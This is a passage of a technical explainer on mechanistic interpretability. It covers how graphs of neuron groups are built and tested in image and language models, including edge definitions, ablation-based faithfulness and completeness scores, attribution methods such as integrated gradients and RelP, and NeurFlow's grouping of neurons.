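# Graphs of neuron groups: building them, comparing them with concept circuits, and testing them

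## What a graph of neuron groups is

A graph of neuron groups represents part of a neural network. Each node is a set of neurons that the person building the graph treats as one unit of explanation, and each edge is a relation between two sets. For example, a graph for an image classifier might show a group of wheel neurons and a group of window neurons feeding into a group of car neurons. Such graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

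The practice began with circuits that researchers worked out by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and then the weights between them. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features, usually single neurons, and whose edges are the network's weights.

### Neurons in image and language models

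InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each of its layers slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The outputs of one filter at every position make up a channel, and this literature calls the whole channel a neuron. Two neurons in neighbouring layers connect through a grid of weights. The earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at a position with a positive weight, and inhibits it when the weight is negative. In one example from Olah and colleagues, a 5 by 5 grid connects a crude curve detector to a more refined one. The positive weights lie along the line of the curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one finds tangents all along it. The researchers then used this description to set every weight by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

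Curve detectors come in families, with each member tuned to a different orientation. These families are an early form of the neuron group. In *Thread*, the series that began with *Zoom In*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) sorted all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into a taxonomy of "neuron groups".

Language models need a little more machinery. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all of them, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector that runs through all the layers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the original form of the MLP as

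$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one token and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, its column of $W_2$, to the residual stream. So a transformer neuron has an input side (what makes it fire) and an output side (what it adds), and one can describe either.

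Reading the values after $\sigma$ and before $W_2$ matters because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so the computation depends on the choice of axes. Interpretability researchers call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. A graph whose nodes are single coordinates of the residual stream is therefore not a neuron graph in the sense used here.

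Edges are also harder to determine than in InceptionV1. A neuron in layer 3 can affect a neuron in layer 20 through the residual stream, either directly or via the components in between, and the size of the effect depends on the text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore let both nodes and edges vary with the input, and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

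### Why people group neurons or replace them

A neuron makes a good node if it responds to only one thing. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could see nothing that the three had in common. They called such neurons polysemantic. Edges between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

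Their explanation was superposition. In one layer of InceptionV1 they had found a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no clean car detector and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A later layer can still recover each signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard treatment of the idea, and it uses networks small enough to study completely.

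Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes: features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons, features encoded nonlinearly, and compositional representations that contain no separate features. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

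Some researchers responded by keeping neurons but making each node a group of them, reasoning that if several neurons carry a feature jointly, the group is a better unit than any single neuron. NeurFlow, a method for image classifiers, groups neurons by what they respond to. Work on neuron communities in language models groups neurons that the model uses together.

Other researchers replaced neurons with learned features. Anthropic (2023) did so because it judged that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes feature activations $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $g$ is a nonlinearity and $f$ has many more entries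 than $x$, and then reconstructs $x$ from $f$. A transcoder is also sparse, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Attribution graphs link such features by their influence on one another. SAEs also work on vision models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find curve detectors that had not been found in any single neuron, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The drawback is that the features come from a trained approximation, which never rebuilds the activations exactly.

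Researchers have openly disputed the case for replacement since October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons, six years after co-writing the essay that proposed it. Cammarata instead blames weak tools and architectural problems that made the later layers overflow. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped contours, since it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. The article also reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (each sign of a neuron's activation, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's new essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

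Some of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at a neuron's inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has a single function, adding "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

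If Cammarata is right, the argument for replacing neurons weakens, but there is still reason to group them, because a graph with too many nodes is unreadable however clean each node is. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

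### What an edge can mean

Edges mean different things in different papers, even when the graphs look similar. An edge between A and B may record influence, meaning that changing A changes B. It may instead record joint use, meaning that A and B matter to the output on the same inputs, or similarity, meaning that A and B respond alike. An invented network with four neurons is enough to show the difference.

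Neurons A and B are in the first layer, and C and D are in the second. C has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from A, so it fires exactly when A does not. D takes its value directly from the input. B has no outgoing connections. The output is ReLU(C + D − 1), which is positive only when C and D both fire. Each of the last four columns gives the output after setting one neuron to zero.

| Input | A | B | C | D | Output | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D |
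|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The influence graph has one edge, from A to C, because A's effect on C is the only effect any of these neurons has on another. The joint-use graph has one edge, between C and D, because removing either one changes the output only on input 1. Removing A changes the output only on input 3, and removing B never changes it. The similarity graph has one edge, between A and B, because their activations are identical. The activations of C and D have zero correlation. The same four neurons therefore produce three graphs with no edges in common.

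B's resemblance to A does not make B matter, so the similarity graph can't be read as an influence graph. Small choices within one definition also change which groups are joined. For example, A and C have a correlation of −1, so a method that uses the absolute value of the correlation would join them too.

Grouping neurons also requires choosing how to calculate the edges between groups from the edges between neurons. If A and B are in one group, the group influences C, although only A contributes to that influence. The group's weight on C is −1 if one adds the members' weights and −0.5 if one averages them. An edge can also disappear when the neurons it connects are put in the same group. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Putting both pathways in a single group labeled "dog head" would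 be sensible, but it would hide the inhibition between them.

In work on circuits, an edge usually represents influence, though the way of estimating it varies. Olah and colleagues use the network's weights, Arora and colleagues define edges as causal influence, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits regression coefficients between features.

### Neuron to Graph is something else

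A graph of neuron groups is easily confused with the graph in *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which describes a single neuron. That method takes the texts on which the neuron fires most strongly and cuts each one down to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half the activation. It masks the remaining tokens in turn to see which ones the neuron depends on, then swaps those tokens for likely substitutes to find other texts that activate the neuron. It stores the resulting sequences in a tree whose nodes are tokens, where each path is a context in which the neuron fires. An edge therefore means that one token precedes another in a text, not that one neuron affects another.

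The tree can also predict where the neuron will fire in new text, which makes the description testable. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same tool, sampled 50 neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. On tokens where the neuron fired, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last. Token patterns evidently describe early neurons better than late ones, which respond to more abstract things. The test conditions were favorable, because the model's activation function may reduce polysemanticity and the test texts came from each neuron's 20 strongest examples. A program can also compare the trees of two neurons to find neurons that behave alike, which would supply similarity edges for a neuron graph.

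### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers can test a graph of influence by ablating units, which means replacing a unit's activation with a constant, either zero or the unit's average over a dataset, and letting the rest of the computation run. Zero is simpler but may push the network into states that never occur in use. The choice of constant can also change the graph. In the four-neuron example, setting A to zero changes the output only on input 3. Setting A to its average of 0.5 changes the output on inputs 1 and 3, and A then has a joint-use edge to both C and D.

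Two scores build on ablation. Arora and colleagues compute them for subject-verb agreement. The model sees a beginning such as "The parents", and the metric $m$ is the score it gives to "are" minus the score it gives to "is". Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every node ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with the circuit itself ablated. With averages over a dataset,

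$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.6, and the model without the circuit scores 1.4. Faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" can be misleading, because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

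Both scores are necessary because, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns, a faithful circuit need not be complete. For example, suppose the model has two redundant routes to the right verb, either of which is enough for the full score of 5. A circuit that contains only one route has a faithfulness of 1. If that route is removed, the other still gives a score of 5, so completeness is also 1, the worst value in the ordinary range.

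Faithfulness can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the ablated parts were lowering the score for the right answer, the circuit alone can score higher than the full model. In the example above, a circuit score of 6 gives a faithfulness of 1.25. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values far below and far above 1 for the small model Pythia-70m, and values of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma-2-2b. Faithfulness approached 1 slowly as the paper's circuits gained features, and a larger circuit sometimes scored worse than a smaller one.

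Two published faithfulness figures may not measure the same thing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) scores faithfulness by task accuracy and by KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predictions stray from the model's. Neither is on the scale above. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which applied both scores to SAE features and to neurons, measures faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, so it leaves the earlier layers intact. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* can remove an edge by setting its coefficient to zero in a linear stand-in for the network. A good result there supports the stand-in, but only an ablation in the original model can show whether it carries over to the network.

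## Scoring which neurons matter and how they influence one another

A language model has too many neurons to draw, so building a neuron graph begins with scoring them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers. Each score estimates how much one neuron affects the output or another neuron. The output scores are used to choose which neurons to include in the graph, and the scores between neurons become its edges.

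In the formulas below, the metric $m$ measures the behaviour of interest, as before. A neuron's activation on a given prompt is $h$, and $h'$ is a baseline that stands for the neuron's absence. The baseline may be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a counterfactual prompt, which is the same text with a crucial word changed ("The parent" for "The parents").

### Masking one neuron at a time

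The most direct score is the effect of ablating, or masking, a single neuron:

$$\text{effect} = m - m(h \leftarrow h')$$

A positive effect means that the neuron was raising the metric. When the baseline comes from another prompt, researchers call this activation patching. Activation patching needs one forward pass for each neuron on each prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

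The effect of a single neuron can also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) masked neurons in a model with 250,880 neurons and measured the loss on the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Masking one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, while disturbances no larger than rounding error changed it by about 0.0001. Neuron rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, so the order was close to random.

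### Gradient times activation

The gradient $\partial m/\partial h$ is the rate at which the metric changes as the neuron changes. A backward pass, the same computation that trains a network, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline predicts the effect of masking:

$$\text{score} = (h - h')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

With a baseline of zero, the score is the activation times the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. The version with a counterfactual baseline is called attribution patching and requires a second forward pass.

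The prediction is exact only if $m$ changes linearly between $h'$ and $h$. Kramár and colleagues found that the prediction often fails in attention, where a head may already put nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes then have almost no effect, although a large one would, so the gradient is close to zero. The prediction can also fail when a component's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the reduction through later layers by 5%, the estimated total effect is only 0.0025.

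Their remedy for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results. They also advise using gradients only to rank the nodes, then patching the top-ranked ones. This removes false positives with little compute, but it misses neurons that were ranked too low to be patched.

### Integrated gradients

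Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the slope at a single point with the average slope on the way from the baseline to the real activation:

$$\text{score} = (h - h')\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\alpha} d\alpha \;\approx\; (h - h')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\alpha = i/n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. Each step needs its own backward pass, and Arora and colleagues use ten.

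The original technique moves the network's input in a straight line from a baseline to the real input. Applying it to internal neurons leaves a choice of what to move, and Arora and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- **Conductance** moves the input, so all the neurons change together, and multiplies each gradient by the neuron's own change at that step.
- **IG-inputs** follows the same path but averages the gradients first, then multiplies by the neuron's total change. This goes wrong when the neuron changes unevenly. If $h = \alpha^2$ and $m = h^2$, the metric rises from 0 to 1. Conductance gives 1 and IG-inputs gives 2/3.
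- **IG-activations** leaves the input alone and moves the activations themselves. Arora and colleagues used it to select neurons. Their formula moves one neuron at a time, but ten backward passes would be far too few for that, so many neurons presumably move together.

IG can also score a neuron by its effect on a neuron in the next layer. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this in image classifiers, scaling activations up from zero in 50 steps. The paper's formula varies one activation but does not specify what happens to the others in the layer.

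### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) requires only one backward pass, through a version of the model that is linear almost everywhere. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted the method from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through the layers and divides it among the units in each layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same idea concurrently and applied it to single neurons.

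The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, RelP treats some of the computed quantities as constants:

- **Normalisation.** RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. RelP keeps the divisor fixed.
- **SiLU.** This nonlinearity is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP keeps $\sigma(x)$ fixed. The slope is then that of a line from the origin to the current point on the curve, where an ordinary gradient would use the tangent. At $x = -1.28$ the curve reaches its lowest point and the tangent is flat, but RelP's slope is 0.22.
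- **Attention.** Each head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. RelP keeps the weights fixed, so it misses any influence a neuron has on where attention goes.
- **Gating.** RelP halves the gradient through a product of two signals.

The gating rule matters because most recent language models use gated MLPs. A neuron's activation is then $\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$, where $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's weight vectors. Once $\sigma$, the sigmoid inside SiLU, is treated as a constant, the activation grows with the square of the input, so multiplying input by gradient gives a score twice the activation. For example, if the activation is $2x \times 3x = 6x^2$ and $x = 1$, the gradient and the score are both 12, but the activation is 6. Halving the score corrects this, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Attribution researchers call this property conservation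 or completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

RelP's full score is $(h - h')$ times the gradient in the linearised model. Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with the patching results, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over each layer's output at each token, so the test provides little evidence about how well RelP ranks single neurons.

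### When neurons can replace one another

Suppose two neurons have activations $a = b = 1$ and the output is $y = \min(1, a + b)$, so either neuron is enough to produce the full output. Masking either one alone leaves $y = \min(1, 1) = 1$, an effect of 0. Masking both gives $y = 0$, an effect of 1. The gradient is also 0, because $y$ is flat around $a + b = 2$.

IG scores depend on the path. If both neurons equal $\alpha$ as it rises from 0 to 1, then $y = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope for each neuron is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the joint effect. If only $a$ rises while $b$ stays at 1, $a + b$ never falls below 1, so the slope is 0 and $a$ scores 0.

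| Method | What moves | Cost per prompt | Score of $a$ and of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one neuron | That neuron, in one jump | One forward pass per neuron | 0 and 0 |
| Masking both | Both, in one jump | One forward pass per group | 1 for the pair |
| Gradient times activation | Nothing | One forward and one backward pass | 0 and 0 |
| IG, one neuron at a time | That neuron, in $n$ steps | $n$ passes each way per neuron | 0 and 0 |
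| IG, joint path | Both together, in $n$ steps | $n$ passes each way | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RelP | Nothing | One forward and one backward pass | 0.5 and 0.5 |

RelP has no rule for min, so the last row treats it like SiLU, as $(a + b)$ times a fixed factor, which here is 1/2.

A score of 0.5 for each neuron doesn't reveal the redundancy, because $y = (a + b)/2$ would produce the same scores with no redundancy. Masking one neuron separates the two cases, since it has an effect of 0.5 in the average and 0 in the minimum. Someone building a graph therefore learns more from scoring and masking together than from either alone.

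Real models contain redundancy of this sort. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues examined six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They first switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. Removing any one of the six neurons then left the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. A gradient score had still singled out these neurons, so their redundancy is evidently less complete than in the min example.

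Gradients can also rate redundant components highly. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied transformers on a sorting task and found components with high gradient scores that each lowered accuracy by only 3.1% when removed alone. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper treats their high scores as an error, but the gradient reflected the importance of the whole group better than removing components one at a time did. The gradient did worse on a second task, reversing a sequence. Removing components it had underrated lowered accuracy by 36.4%, compared with 10.1% for those it had overrated, though results varied widely between training runs.

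Adding up the effects of masking single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of masking them together. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. Masking a whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases, even though the neurons' separate effects added up to a decrease in all 50. Measurement error may explain part of the mismatch because the separate effects were so small.

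### What absolute values hide

Many methods drop the sign of a score. Shilov and colleagues use

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. Suppose three neurons have signed scores of (2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2) on two prompts. Their signed averages are 2, −2 and 0, but all three have an average absolute score of 2. Absolute values keep the neuron with mixed effects from disappearing, at the price of making a neuron that promotes the answer look the same as one that suppresses it. A group built from such scores may contain neurons that work against each other. The scores also no longer add up to the output.

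Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of their gradient estimate on each prompt and then average, but they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average effect. For the neuron with mixed effects, their method would therefore give an estimate of 2 when the true effect is 0, even if the gradient estimate on every prompt were exact.

Cao and colleagues select neurons by absolute score but keep the sign on the edges, so their graphs can still show inhibition. In their case studies, Arora and colleagues keep neurons whose signed score is at least 0.5% of the metric. As written, that rule leaves out every neuron that counts against the answer.

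### From neuron scores to edges

To score an edge, one replaces the metric with the target neuron's activation. In RelP, the effect of a source neuron $s$ on a target $t$ is $h_s\,\partial h_t/\partial h_s$, again in the linearised model. Arora and colleagues then divide this effect by the target's activation and multiply by the target's score, which gives the part of the output that flows through the edge. For example, if a source accounts for 1 of a target's activation of 4, and the target's score is 2, the edge gets 0.5.

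The edge from a source neuron to a target neuron can be scored by its direct effect, which is measured by blocking the gradient at the MLPs between them, or by its total effect, which is measured by letting the gradient through. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allowed up to 500,000 edges per prompt. Direct-effect edges gave better circuits than total-effect edges or integrated gradients (IG), reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

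The same choice affects neuron scores. Blocking the gradient underrates neurons whose effects pass through later MLPs, while letting it through can credit both an earlier and a later neuron with the same effect. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the two variants of RelP shared 42 of their top 50 neurons in the small model Pythia-1B but only 356 of their top 1,024. The choice therefore matters much less for a short list of neurons than for a long one.

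Olah and colleagues took edges directly from the weights of image classifiers. Cao and colleagues compared that method with integrated gradients (IG) by removing the 16 neurons each ranked highest for a target neuron, then checking how many of the target's 50 most activating image patches changed. Removing the neurons IG chose changed more of the patches, by 8.2 percentage points in ResNet50 and 1.3 in GoogLeNet. Gradients also work between layers that aren't adjacent, where no single set of weights connects the neurons.

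### Recovering the 28 addition neurons

Testing a score requires neurons whose role researchers have established in some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set. The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and later converting 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

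Distributed alignment search (DAS) located the mechanism. It learns a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying the activation along them from one prompt into another changes the answer predictably. For the calendar and clock tasks, DAS could isolate the inputs to the sum just before the MLP in layer 18 and the result just after it, so the addition was happening in that MLP.

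Next, they looked for neurons that write to the directions carrying the result. With $d$ as a neuron's output vector (its column of $W_2$) and the learned directions as the columns of $R$, the share of $d$ that lies along them is

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

For addition, 28 neurons had $\omega > 0.4$, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold selected 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28. The neurons fire periodically as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

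Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 left accuracy at 86%. Most of the new errors involved large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods.

Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to test their gradient score. For each task, they averaged the score over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18. These included 17 of the 28 reference neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons drawn at random from the layer would include 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the score identifies relevant neurons even though computing it requires no knowledge of the task.

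The gap between addition (61%) and weekdays (93%) is harder to interpret, because a list of 40 has more room for the 15 weekday neurons than for the 28 addition neurons. The other neurons on the lists may be false alarms or real addition neurons that fell below the threshold. The test also started with the right layer, whereas a search through a whole model would have to find it.

### Comparing the scores with each other

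Shilov and colleagues also compared eight scores by how well their full method, which groups neurons that often score highly together, worked with each. They used each score to select five neurons per layer on a million prompts. They then counted the test prompts on which at least one resulting group was both necessary and sufficient for its layers' contribution to the prediction. The table gives this coverage for the first 10,000 groups.

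| Score (absolute values throughout) | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
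| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups (baseline) | 2.91% |

Strong activation alone is a poor sign that a neuron matters to the prediction. All three scores without a gradient did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, though that baseline had an advantage because it reused the neurons selected by the best score and only mixed up which group they belonged to. The top four scores differed only slightly, and the comparison did not include IG, RelP or masking.

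Cao and colleagues compared IG with six alternatives in image classifiers. They removed random sets of up to 50 neurons and checked whether the sets with higher total scores changed the target neuron's top images more. IG's scores correlated with these changes more strongly than those from LRP, SmoothGrad, saliency and guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP did about as well as IG, but both it and SmoothGrad took longer to run. A statistical method called knockoffs ranked neurons poorly. For single neurons, IG's correlation was above 0.6 in every layer, and it fell as the sets grew, as one would expect if neurons interact.

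LRP performed worse than IG in that test, but RelP, which derives from LRP, outperformed IG in almost all of the tests that Arora and colleagues ran on subject-verb agreement in language models. The networks, propagation rules and targets differed between the two comparisons, so neither ranking establishes which score to use elsewhere.

RelP and IG often select mostly the same neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared neuron circuits from RelP with circuits from EAP-IG, a patching method that uses integrated gradients. Under zero ablation, the circuits were almost equally necessary to their tasks, with scores of 0.50 for RelP and 0.49 for EAP-IG. Under mean ablation, RelP's score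 fell to 0.45 while EAP-IG's stayed at 0.49.

For larger components, plain gradients can do as well as RelP. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08, the same as a plain gradient method with counterfactual baselines. The two IG variants averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74.

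## Grouping neurons by what they respond to in image classifiers

Once neurons have been ranked by score, the next step is to sort them into groups. One approach is to group neurons that respond to the same things. Cao and colleagues built NeurFlow to do this automatically for image classifiers. It draws one graph per class, such as "bee" or "great white shark", starting at the class's output neuron and working back through the layers. Cao and colleagues contrast it with concept graphs such as the Visual Concept Connectome, which do not identify the neurons responsible for each concept. They tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (the same architecture as InceptionV1) with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

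### From image patches to neuron groups

NeurFlow takes the images that the network assigns to the class and cuts each one into patches at full, half and quarter size, with neighbouring patches overlapping by half. This gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches per image and roughly 2,500 per class. NeurFlow defines a neuron's "concept" as the 50 patches that activate it most strongly.

The patches all come from one class, so they show only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In a graph for a class of car, it would look like an ordinary car detector.

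The next step is to find the earlier neurons that shape a neuron's concept. Let $V_a$ be the top 50 patches of neuron $a$, and let $V_a^{\bar S}$ be its top 50 after a set $S$ of neurons has gone from the preceding layer. The core concept neurons of $a$ are the set of at most $\tau$ neurons whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in place:

$$\mathbb{S}_a = \underset{|S| \le \tau}{\arg\min}\; \left|V_a^{\bar S} \cap V_a\right|$$

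Searching for this set directly is infeasible because, with $\tau = 16$, a layer of 1,024 neurons has about $6 \times 10^{34}$ candidate sets. NeurFlow scores every neuron in the preceding layer with integrated gradients over the 50 patches and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. It then repeats this for each neuron it kept. The limit of 16 applies to each target neuron separately, so the graph may contain 16 neurons in the last hidden layer it covers and up to 256 in the one before.

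A neuron's 50 patches may show several different things, so NeurFlow splits them into "semantic groups". It describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in the preceding layer. Agglomerative clustering then repeatedly merges the closest patches or clusters. NeurFlow chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score. If a patch lies at an average distance $p$ from the rest of its own cluster and $q$ from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is $(q - p)/\max(p, q)$. With $p = 2$ and $q = 8$ it is 0.75, which indicates a clear separation. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so the search starts at two, and NeurFlow splits every neuron's patches even when they all show the same thing.

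A second round of clustering joins semantic groups from different neurons, this time using average activations in the neurons' own layer. Neurons with semantic groups in the same cluster form a neuron group. If neuron 1 responds to wheels and windows, neuron 2 to wheels, and neuron 3 to windows, then neurons 1 and 2 form a wheel group, and neurons 1 and 3 form a window group. Letting groups overlap is a sensible way to handle polysemantic neurons, which would otherwise each have to go in only one group.

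The edge from an earlier neuron $s$ to the $j$-th semantic group of a later neuron $a$ has the weight

$$w(a, s, V_{a,j}) = \frac{T(a, s, V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s' \in \mathbb{S}_a} \left|T(a, s', V_{a,j})\right|}$$

where $T$ is the integrated-gradients score, calculated on the patches in that semantic group alone. The absolute weights into each semantic group add up to 1, so a weight gives a neuron's share of the influence but not the size of the effect.

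The weight also depends on the semantic groups of the later neuron but not on those of the earlier one. In the example above, neuron 1 contributes its full weight to the edges of both the wheel group and the window group, even if it influences a later neuron only through its response to wheels.

Finally, GPT-4o labels the groups. Cao and colleagues prompt it to describe the visible features that a group's patches share, ignoring outliers. They then prompt it to match those features with those of the groups that feed in from the layer below, or to answer that nothing matches. They demonstrated this on the great white shark class and considered the labels correct, but did not measure the accuracy of the labels or of the explanations linking them. GPT-4o is shown only pictures, so its explanation of how features combine can be convincing even if the network doesn't combine them that way.

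### Adding up the edges between two groups

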